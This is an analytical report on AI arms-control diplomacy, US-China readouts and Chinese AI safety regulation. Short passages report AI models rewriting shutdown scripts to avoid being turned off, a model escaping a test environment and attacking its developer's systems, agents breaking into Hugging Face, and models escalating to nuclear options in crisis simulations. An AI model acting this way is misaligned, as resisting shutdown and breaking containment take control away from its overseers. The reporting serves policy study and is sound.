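Governments' statements and votes differ most on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi also affirmed that humans should control such decisions. But according to the UN, the United States, Britain and France all voted no a year later when the General Assembly voted on maintaining "human control and oversight". Russia, Israel and North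 Korea, three of the other six countries with nuclear weapons, also voted no.

A government could have voted no without wanting AI to launch missiles. The resolution's sponsors made their demand "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", language that nuclear powers often resist, and a government may accept a limit it has set itself and still refuse to let others define it. But the governments that voted no passed up an easy way to reassure their rivals. They could have voted yes and explained their reservations about the wording, as UN diplomats often do.

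There is some experimental evidence for the danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models played the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A game played by older chatbots is weak evidence of how a real command system would behave, but the results are still a good reason to want a person in charge of such a system.

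Russia accepts UN discussion of AI as long as it excludes military uses. Alimov appealed to "human-centeredness" when he criticised Trump's renaming of AI, but Russia has voted against every resolution in the table, including the one on human control of nuclear weapons. Its own draft resolution on AI, which another UN committee approved days after the Geneva conference, leaves out military uses.

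American opposition is more consistent with American rhetoric, since the Trump administration openly rejects global controls. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in November 2025 the United States also joined Russia among the five opponents of a general resolution on military AI, which 166 countries supported. But a foreign government that negotiated with Biden's diplomats over responsible use in 2024 would have seen the American position reverse within about a year.

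China calls for restraint more often than the United States or Russia, and obstructs agreement less openly. In a 2021 position paper it asked major powers to develop military AI prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It later declined to sign the texts of the last two summits on military AI and abstained on a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Chinese diplomats could reasonably say that they want a binding protocol and see little use in Western-led declarations, but that does not explain the abstention, because the resolution was meant to lead to a binding protocol. Abstaining lets China keep its reputation for supporting a ban without pressing Russia, its partner, to accept negotiations.

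Beijing has put more effort into its own First Committee resolution, on cooperation in the peaceful use of technology. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning welcomed its approval at a briefing on 2 November 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It was the fourth such text China had submitted since 2021. The resolution asks for protection of developing countries' rights to the technology and urges governments to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. China is thus using the UN's disarmament committee to argue against export controls, which brings the containment and development frames into a debate about weapons.

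Britain is less keen on a treaty than its votes suggest. It backed the early resolutions on autonomous weapons while arguing that existing law was enough. India was more direct, calling a binding treaty premature and voting against the first resolution.

### Is a vague agreement better than none?

Diplomats often defend vague wording because it lets governments agree to something before they agree on what it means. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the Geneva outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively. A diplomat who was there told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility", with a short deadline.

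The word "elaborate" does leave open the possibility of a binding treaty. In 2019, at Russia's own suggestion, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. Losing the word "protocol" in Geneva was more serious, because the cybercrime negotiators knew they were writing a treaty, whereas the CCW's members have agreed only to write "an instrument".

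A narrow rule can also work without inspectors. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but still let armies use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Even without inspections, armies have not made blinding lasers a normal weapon. It helped that the ban covered one recognisable kind of weapon that few generals thought they needed. Autonomy is useful in many weapons, so a ban on it would be harder for armies to accept.

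The record on autonomous weapons is less encouraging. In 2019 the CCW's members, including the United States, Russia, China and India, agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which was that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Negotiations had still not begun by 2026, and governments instead promised two more years of talks, which suggests that vague agreements don't naturally become more precise. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a treaty, complained to the Associated Press that states had found it sufficient "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

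The strongest objection to vague wording is that no one can check whether a government has complied. Suppose an army lets a computer pick 50 targets and gives an officer ten minutes to approve them all. The army's government could call that "appropriate" human judgment, while a rival government could call it a rubber stamp. The summit texts and the American declaration allow both readings, so neither government could show that the other had broken its word.

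More precise wording would help, but compliance would still be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they could measure neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same outside. But an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may be the same aircraft with different software, which its owner can replace after the inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for arms control on AI, and favour starting with confidence-building measures that make military programmes more transparent.

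Compliance would be easier to judge with some rules than with others. If governments banned autonomous weapons that attack people, or limited how long a weapon may search for targets, outsiders could compare what happened on a battlefield with what a government had promised. They might not be able to prove a violation, but they would know what counted as one. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" from the Geneva text was therefore a loss, because that part could have specified what armies must not do.

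Countries that want such rules could negotiate them outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the CCW did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and got clear bans that the United States, Russia and China never joined. The landmine treaty still greatly reduced the use and trade of mines, even among countries that never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it, citing the threat from Russia, which is not bound by it. If the countries that build most autonomous weapons stayed out of a treaty on them, its members would face the same pressure to leave, probably sooner, because they would be giving up a technology that armies are only beginning to use.

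## How do Washington and Beijing describe the same talks?

The United States and China have also negotiated about AI directly, outside the UN. They held their first official talks in Geneva in May 2024, and their leaders have discussed AI at several meetings since. After each meeting, each government publishes its own summary, called a readout, and chooses what to leave out. A commitment is harder to deny later if both readouts include it.

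| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Recorded by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 (officials) | AI must be safe and trustworthy; China misuses it | The UN should lead; American restrictions are unfair | A constructive discussion |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same, in nearly the same words | The nuclear commitment, and prudence about military AI |
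| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | No mention of AI in the fact sheet | The leaders agreed to launch an AI dialogue, according to a university institute | Nothing on AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; both leaders adopt the term | An "AI Dialogue"; nothing on the term | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | AI must stay under human control; nothing on military AI | No specific commitment on AI |

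### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. Both governments called the discussion constructive, but they also listed complaints in their readouts. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against restrictions on their AI industry. Both accounts could be accurate, since each government was mainly reporting what it had said.

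In August 2024, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* translates the Chinese press release, which announced that the two sides would arrange a second round of AI talks. In the same release, Wang told the United States to stop its "economic and technological suppression of China". The second round did not take place before Biden left office.

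The Lima commitment is the clearest the two countries have made on AI. Both governments reported that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches was fairly easy to make, because neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war. It also leaves a lot open, because an officer who relied entirely on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would count as a human in control. Still, if either government gave a machine the authority to launch, the other could cite the promise in that government's own readout of the talks.

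### A dialogue that only one side mentioned

Washington's and Beijing's accounts differed most over Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that the two leaders had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. A centre at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

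The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths, beef and poultry. The White House probably left AI out because it was presenting the trip to American workers and farmers, as the full title makes clear, and a promise to talk about AI would not have brought them any sales.

Washington was silent about the dialogue at first, but the White House announced one itself four months later, which supports Beijing's account. Fox News reported a similar gap over Taiwan, which the White House readout omitted and the Chinese readout centred on. A subject's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the leaders did not discuss it.

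American specialists were cautious about the results. The DigiChina forum on the visit called the promise of the newly announced channels "uncertain". By the time Trump and Xi met in Washington, officials had held one formal round of AI talks, in 2024, and had promised further talks at least twice.

### The Washington texts, line by line

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit late on Friday 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. China's version appeared the next day, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives it in English.

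| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Status | "established" | "agreed to establish" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
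| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two versions use different names for the technology but are otherwise similar enough to suggest that officials agreed on the wording beforehand. The stated purpose is almost identical, including the order of "risks and benefits". Both governments also promised only to exchange views, which commits neither to accepting a limit.

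The small difference between "by November", which sets a deadline, and "in November", which names the month, could mislead readers. Sputnik's Chinese edition translated the White House's phrase as "before November", so its readers would have expected a meeting in October at the latest.

Both governments also called the November meeting the "next" one, although they had only just announced the dialogue. They may have been counting the previous weekend's talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that negotiators preparing for the summit discussed AI alongside trade in those talks.

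AI is seventh of the eight points in Xinhua's full Chinese list of results, after cooperation against drug crime and before the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The order may not reflect importance, and the Chinese business outlet Caixin put the AI incident channel in its headline. The Chinese text separately says that the two armed forces will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication. It is unclear whether officials would use the military line or the AI channel if an AI-controlled drone crossed a border.

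*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the Chinese statement as light on details and said the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That would be an improvement on 2024, when the AI talks lapsed after one round.

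### Did Xi adopt "super intelligence"?

Trump said on 25 September that Xi had agreed to his new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", according to Webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026), and the White House repeated the claim that night. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was much more careful, saying that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", as translated in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

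A government can respect another government's term without adopting it. Chinese officials repeat Xi's chosen phrases exactly, so if he had adopted this one, it would have appeared in their documents. Instead, the ministry spokesperson used "artificial intelligence" in the same statement, and Xinhua used it throughout its account of the summit.

In September, Chinese reports quoted Trump as saying that "artificial intelligence" concerned humanity's future, although he had already begun promoting the term "super intelligence". In November, Xinhua reported that he had proposed cooperation on *chaoji zhineng*, "super intelligence", while Xi, in the same readout, spoke of *rengong zhineng*, "artificial intelligence". By then Beijing was apparently willing to use Trump's term when reporting his remarks, but not when reporting Xi's.

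Xi may have said something polite in private that Trump took for agreement. Either way, the concession required almost nothing of Beijing and let Trump announce a success.

### What each government told its own public

After the summit, officials in both capitals denied that they had moved towards the other side's position. Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that this "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Kratsios again rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

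According to Sputnik's Chinese edition, a foreign reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 28 September whether China was changing its position on AI governance. The reporter said that China had favoured broad multilateral rules, while the Americans wanted something limited to safety and early warning, and that the new arrangement looked more like the American idea. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun did not answer directly, but said that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In Xinhua's fuller version, he added that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, and that this would help build a stable relationship based on respect.

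The reporter had a point, because the agreement contains none of China's usual requests for open access, help for developing countries or an end to technology barriers. Beijing could reply that it gave up nothing, because a bilateral channel does not prevent the UN from doing more.

A few days later, a commentary on the state-run site China Economic Net gave Chinese readers a more ambitious description of the talks. It said the two countries could use the dialogue to improve risk assessment, deal with sudden hazards and build rules for global governance, the last of which Kratsios had ruled out. The commentary also criticised countries that build technology barriers, without naming the United States. It listed disinformation, privacy leaks, discrimination and malicious use as risks, but did not describe an AI system escaping its developers.

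Asia Times reported that in July, after Reuters revealed that the talks were planned, Chinese state media and commentators were already claiming that the Trump administration wanted them because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. American coverage also presented the talks as part of a rivalry. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that Trump had made beating China his main concern in AI, and interpreted the agreement as an acknowledgement that China was a serious competitor.

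The conflicting accounts may have made the talks easier to hold. Trump had denounced global regulation at the UN that same week and could not easily have defended an agreement that sounded like it. Xi would have had trouble explaining an agreement that accepted American leadership. But each public now expects something the other government has promised not to deliver.

### Shenzhen and the military understanding

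Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Xinhua's readout, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump reportedly wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

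The Chinese readout leaves out what Trump said about regulation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control that day. Someone who read only the Chinese readout would have thought the meeting much more harmonious.

The most important claim came the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

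The Chinese readout neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's account. It contains nothing about military AI, and Xi's remark about human control was general enough to apply to civilian systems such as chatbots or power stations. Beijing may have had reasons to leave the matter out, such as not wanting to describe its armed forces' plans. But both governments reported the nuclear commitment made in Lima, while only the American side reported the military one from Shenzhen, and it did so through a television interview with a finance official.

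Even the American version is uncertain. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported a narrower understanding, that AI should not launch major military strikes by itself. A human would have to decide to begin any major operation, but a drone could then choose its own target. The broader rule, that humans must be involved in every military decision that uses AI, might require the drone to get approval for each target. It would also be hard to reconcile with missile defences that fire automatically, which both countries would want to keep. Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

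American diplomacy elsewhere gives some reason to doubt the broader version, in which Trump accepted human involvement in every military decision that uses AI. Within a day of Bessent's interview, the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" from its text. If Trump had accepted such a commitment, American diplomats could have offered at least that in Geneva, but they preferred voluntary guidelines.

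The two countries were also still competing over technology. Three days before the meeting, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an agreement that Washington had signed with nine countries on AI supply chains. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive" small circles, according to the state-run China News Service. Udinmwen reported that Washington was also strengthening a ban on Chinese companies while it announced the military understanding. Chinese commentators who see American safety talk as containment could easily interpret both measures the same way.

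### Did the November exchange take place?

There is no clear public evidence that the exchange promised for November took place as a separate round of talks. The Korea Times had expected the exchange to be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments could say they kept their promise, since Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. But a few remarks between presidents are a poor substitute for a day of talks between officials on how to respond to an escaped AI agent. Xinhua's readout from Shenzhen mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

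It is also uncertain whether the channel works. The two governments agreed in September to establish it, but their announcements did not give a starting date or name the offices that would run it. They may have settled these details privately, but until one of them reports a test or a real exchange, the channel is best treated as a plan.

The two governments have not publicly defined an "incident" either. Stan reported that during the talks before the summit, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. That would leave each government to decide what threatens it. The Chinese word in the agreement, *shijian*, is broader and can mean an incident or an event.

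The Hugging Face break-in shows why the definition matters. OpenAI's models attacked another American company, so Washington might have considered the attack a domestic matter. But if the same agents had entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers could have mistaken the intrusion for an attack by the American government. A quick warning from American officials might then have prevented retaliation, but they would have had to admit that an American company had lost control of its system, perhaps before they knew how. Chinese officials would also have had to believe them, even though a government that had launched a real attack could tell the same story.

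Berkowitz reported that some had compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the cold war. The line between Washington and Moscow was useful partly because both governments kept it open when relations were bad. China has not always kept its channels with the United States open. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

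These episodes suggest that the two governments may want different things from a channel. American officials generally see it as a tool for a crisis, whereas Beijing has often treated contact as conditional on good behaviour. Guo's description of the AI talks as part of building a relationship based on respect fits this pattern. If Beijing suspended the channel over a dispute about Taiwan, it would be unavailable just when a misunderstood AI incident would be most dangerous. The planned military memorandum is a hopeful sign, but its value will also depend on whether officials answer when relations are bad.

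### Who leads the talks?

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation in Geneva. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from China's internet regulator and its science and industry ministries, but Beijing's choice of leader suggests that it saw the meeting largely as a matter of managing relations with the United States.

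By September 2026, trade negotiators had taken over the subject. In the talks before the summit, Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel. His counterpart was Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations with the United States. The passages announcing the dialogue do not name anyone to lead it, so the two men may hand it over to others.

The choice of Bessent fits Washington's concern about cyberattacks, since a treasury secretary has good reason to worry about AI attacks on banks. Bessent and He also had an established relationship, and both could reach their presidents quickly.

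A disadvantage of having the same people negotiate about tariffs, chips and AI incidents is that they can make concessions on one issue depend on concessions on another. Beijing might offer help with safety in return for looser chip controls, or Washington might withhold a warning system until China buys more soybeans. Such bargaining could produce agreements that specialists alone would never reach, but it also means that a quarrel over trade could interrupt the safety talks.

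Neither man commands soldiers, which is another reason for caution about the military understanding. Xinhua named He, Wang Yi and two senior Party officials among those attending in Shenzhen, but no military officer. Defence officials will eventually have to write down any AI rule the armed forces are to follow.

### Can both sides sign by disagreeing?

Diplomats have used differing descriptions to get past a dispute before. When the United States and China established relations in 1979, the English text of their joint communiqué said Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text used *chengren*, which is closer to "recognises". The difference helped the two governments open embassies and trade for decades without agreeing about Taiwan, though they still argue about what Washington accepted.

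The two names for the AI dialogue should cause less trouble. Trump's order gives "super intelligence" the existing legal meaning of AI, so for now the American and Chinese texts cover the same technology. That could change if Congress reserved the term for systems beyond human ability, as some Democrats want. The Americans might then argue that the channel was only for such systems, while the Chinese could still expect a call about any serious AI incident. A sentence stating that both names refer to the same systems would prevent this without either leader having to give up his preferred term.

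Disagreement about the purpose of the talks is more likely to cause trouble. If Beijing brings up global rules or chip controls, American officials may accuse it of changing the subject. If Washington refuses to discuss them, Chinese commentators could cite the refusal as further evidence that it wants safety only on its own terms. The two sides could still exchange warnings despite this disagreement if they had agreed on what to warn each other about.

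An earlier agreement on hacking shows why it helps for both governments to publish the same commitment. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Both governments published the promise and set up a dialogue and a hotline for complaints. Security researchers recorded fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies the following year, although the decline had begun before the agreement. When American officials later accused China of breaking its word, they could point to a specific act that Beijing had publicly renounced.

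They could not do that with the Shenzhen understanding. If a Chinese weapon killed people without human approval, Beijing could say it had never announced a rule against this, and if the United States violated the understanding, Beijing could cite only Bessent's interview in response. Trump and Xi are due to have another chance to fix this at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Even without a treaty, a single sentence on military AI that both governments were willing to publish would improve on the Shenzhen understanding.

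## Do governments act on the risks they describe?

Scott Bessent told CNBC that humans would always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it.

Listeners can still learn from cheap talk when the speaker's interests are close enough to their own, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer, so neither has much reason to mislead the other when it promises not to let that happen. Each has more reason to mislead when it says that it takes safety seriously and the other should slow down, because it would gain an advantage if the other did.

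A costly signal is a statement or act that a government would avoid if it did not mean it, because it harms an insincere government more than a sincere one. Suppose any government values a rival's trust at 10 points. An honest government that let foreign inspectors into a laboratory might lose 4 points in secrets, but a cheating one might lose 12 because the inspectors would find what it was hiding, so only the honest government would let them in. Either would lose about 1 point by giving a speech about safety, so both would give one and the rival would learn nothing. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe. This was a costly signal because a leader planning an invasion would have needed those tanks.

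Four questions help to tell the two apart:

- Does the statement cost the government money, power or a commercial advantage?
- Is it specific enough for outsiders to notice if the government breaks it?
- Does the government say the same thing at home and abroad?
- Does the commitment survive a new leader or a change in the market?

A government can also make large sacrifices for a goal other than the one foreigners hope it cares about. This matters most in China, where the strictest AI rules are about censorship.

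### China's answer to the safety institutes

Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris summit in February 2025 and called it China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that it is a network of existing organisations. Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. The association's listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

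Some of the people behind the association are clearly worried. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, has signed international statements on catastrophic risk. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote a newspaper article about the launch, though the association's website does not list her.

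AI safety institutes have little power over companies. The British and American institutes test advanced models, while the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Its leaders have credibly claimed official support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship with the government. They think the government backed it mostly to gain a place in global talks. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) also describes the association as China's attempt to be included among the other institutes.

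Even the organisation's name differs by audience. In Chinese, it is a "research network" for AI "development and safety", while the English name puts safety before development.

In July 2026 CnAISDA organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on testing advanced AI and protecting critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). One co-host, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, belongs to the state's foreign-language publishing group. The meeting may have been useful, but it is consistent with the view that CnAISDA's main job is outreach.

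Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the Shanghai conference, thinks foreigners are wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing division of labour, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models and institutes in Beijing define the risks to test for. Triolo also found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand to see a company's model before release. The laboratory also builds its own models, so its rivals would have reason to object if it had that power.

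### What Chinese companies must do

China's binding rules for AI services, which mainly target politically sensitive content, take a lot of work to follow. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company has to complete a security assessment and register its model. A standard from TC260 calls for providers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 content risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable.

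Regulators also punish large companies. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's internet regulator sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng AI, two ByteDance apps, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also describes stricter enforcement that year. So Beijing can punish its technology companies when it wants to, but it has not yet used this power much against the dangers of weapons and AI takeover that its own regulators describe.

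The registration system would be a poor tool for that in any case. It does not record updates, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, so the many models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025 appear as three entries (DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi). An outsider cannot tell from the registry whether anyone reassessed a new version that was far better at hacking. A state-led safety benchmark announced in July 2026 might fill some of the gap, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the everyday problems of data leaks and invented facts among the benchmark's targets.

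On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. The news site Ifeng reported that developers would also have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. A legal duty to report incidents would be credible evidence of the government's concern, because Chinese companies would have to admit failures like those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. So far this is only a plan, and it includes transition periods and exemptions for experiments.

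China has dropped or softened planned AI rules when it wanted economic growth, so there is reason to wait for the final text of any new ones. Its cabinet put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025, after DeepSeek's success had made AI central to hopes for growth. Regulators also softened their 2023 rules for AI services between the draft and the final version, when the government wanted to revive the economy after its COVID-19 lockdowns. Xi Jinping has led China throughout, so nobody knows how its safety policies would fare under another leader.

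The courts have also been cautious. In a recent opinion, the Supreme People's Court said that providers of AI software are liable for harm only if they were at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). An official commentary adds that developers of more autonomous systems must take more care, which would at least give a court grounds to act if an AI agent broke into someone's network.

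### What Chinese laboratories reveal

Concordia AI (2025) reported that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments. Chinese companies have published few test results since then. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 models (3.6 percent), and only nine models had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

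The figure makes Chinese companies look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts minor releases as well as major ones and goes back to a time when hardly any company anywhere published such tests. But a lack of resources only partly explains their record. Chinese developers told Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that American chip controls leave them with less computing power for safety tests. That may be true, but publishing the results of tests they have already run takes almost no computing power. Graylin also found that the laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter and that loss of control is mostly not among their priorities.

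DeepSeek recently went further and paid Concordia AI to test one of its models, for a fee agreed in advance regardless of the results. The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model beat human baselines on some biology tests. It also rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without added guardrails, and in 12 percent with them.

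The shutdown result needs careful interpretation, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and may have behaved differently. Still, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, paid for the research and let an outsider publish embarrassing findings that DeepSeek had no right to edit. The findings are evidence against Hu Xijin's claim to Chinese readers that runaway AI was an American problem.

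### Open models and the fear of misuse

Open models would be the hardest thing for China to give up to reduce AI risk. Ifeng cites research in which Chinese models accounted for 17.1 percent of open-model downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8 percent for American models. Open models help Chinese companies that struggle to charge for AI at home win customers abroad, and they support Xi's promise to share AI with developing countries. But once an open model is released, its developer can't withdraw any dangerous abilities it has. Hall (2026) points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of these models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

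On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on managing AI risk. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company will test every model it wants to open-source for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will run these tests without the guardrails it adds to its own service. It will also compare each model with others, and the strongest will face stricter review.

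| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Pass the safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to the best open model or better, but below the best closed ones | Further analysis, stricter safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to the best models of any kind | Committee approval, and proof of a wide margin below the company's red lines |

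DeepSeek would therefore give up some releases if it kept its word. But the limit between L1 and L2 moves whenever a competitor openly releases a more dangerous model. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that a second model adds little danger if criminals can already download one just as capable, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful would set the standard for all of them. The August model was below the best open models in every area that Concordia AI tested, so it would apparently have counted as L1. The ethics committee also consists of employees, and it consults outside experts only when it sees a need.

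MiniMax, another Chinese company, made a more definite sacrifice in December when it held back some abilities from the public version of its M4 model, which had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times report, praises this as responsible but also complains that "some still hype so-called safety risks of open-source models", especially Chinese ones. Global Times accepts that the danger is real when a Chinese company acts on it, yet calls the same danger hype when an American mentions it.

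The companies' restraint does not prove that Beijing shares their fears, because the government did not announce either decision. It did introduce new export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI judged that these would not end the release of open models. Export controls would hurt China, but foreigners would find it hard to tell the motive behind them. A government worried about terrorists would restrict a dangerous model everywhere, while one protecting its technology would keep it from foreigners. MiniMax is offering the abilities it held back only to approved research institutions in China, which fits either motive.

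### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a safety accord with Trump at the White House, two weeks after he called fear of AI takeover a hoax. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

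The accord had no dates at first. In early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies accepted some:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

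These dates make the accord easier to check than most statements about AI safety. In January, anyone can ask Meta to name its auditor. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The standards are "internal", so each company decides how strict they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had safety teams long before the accord.

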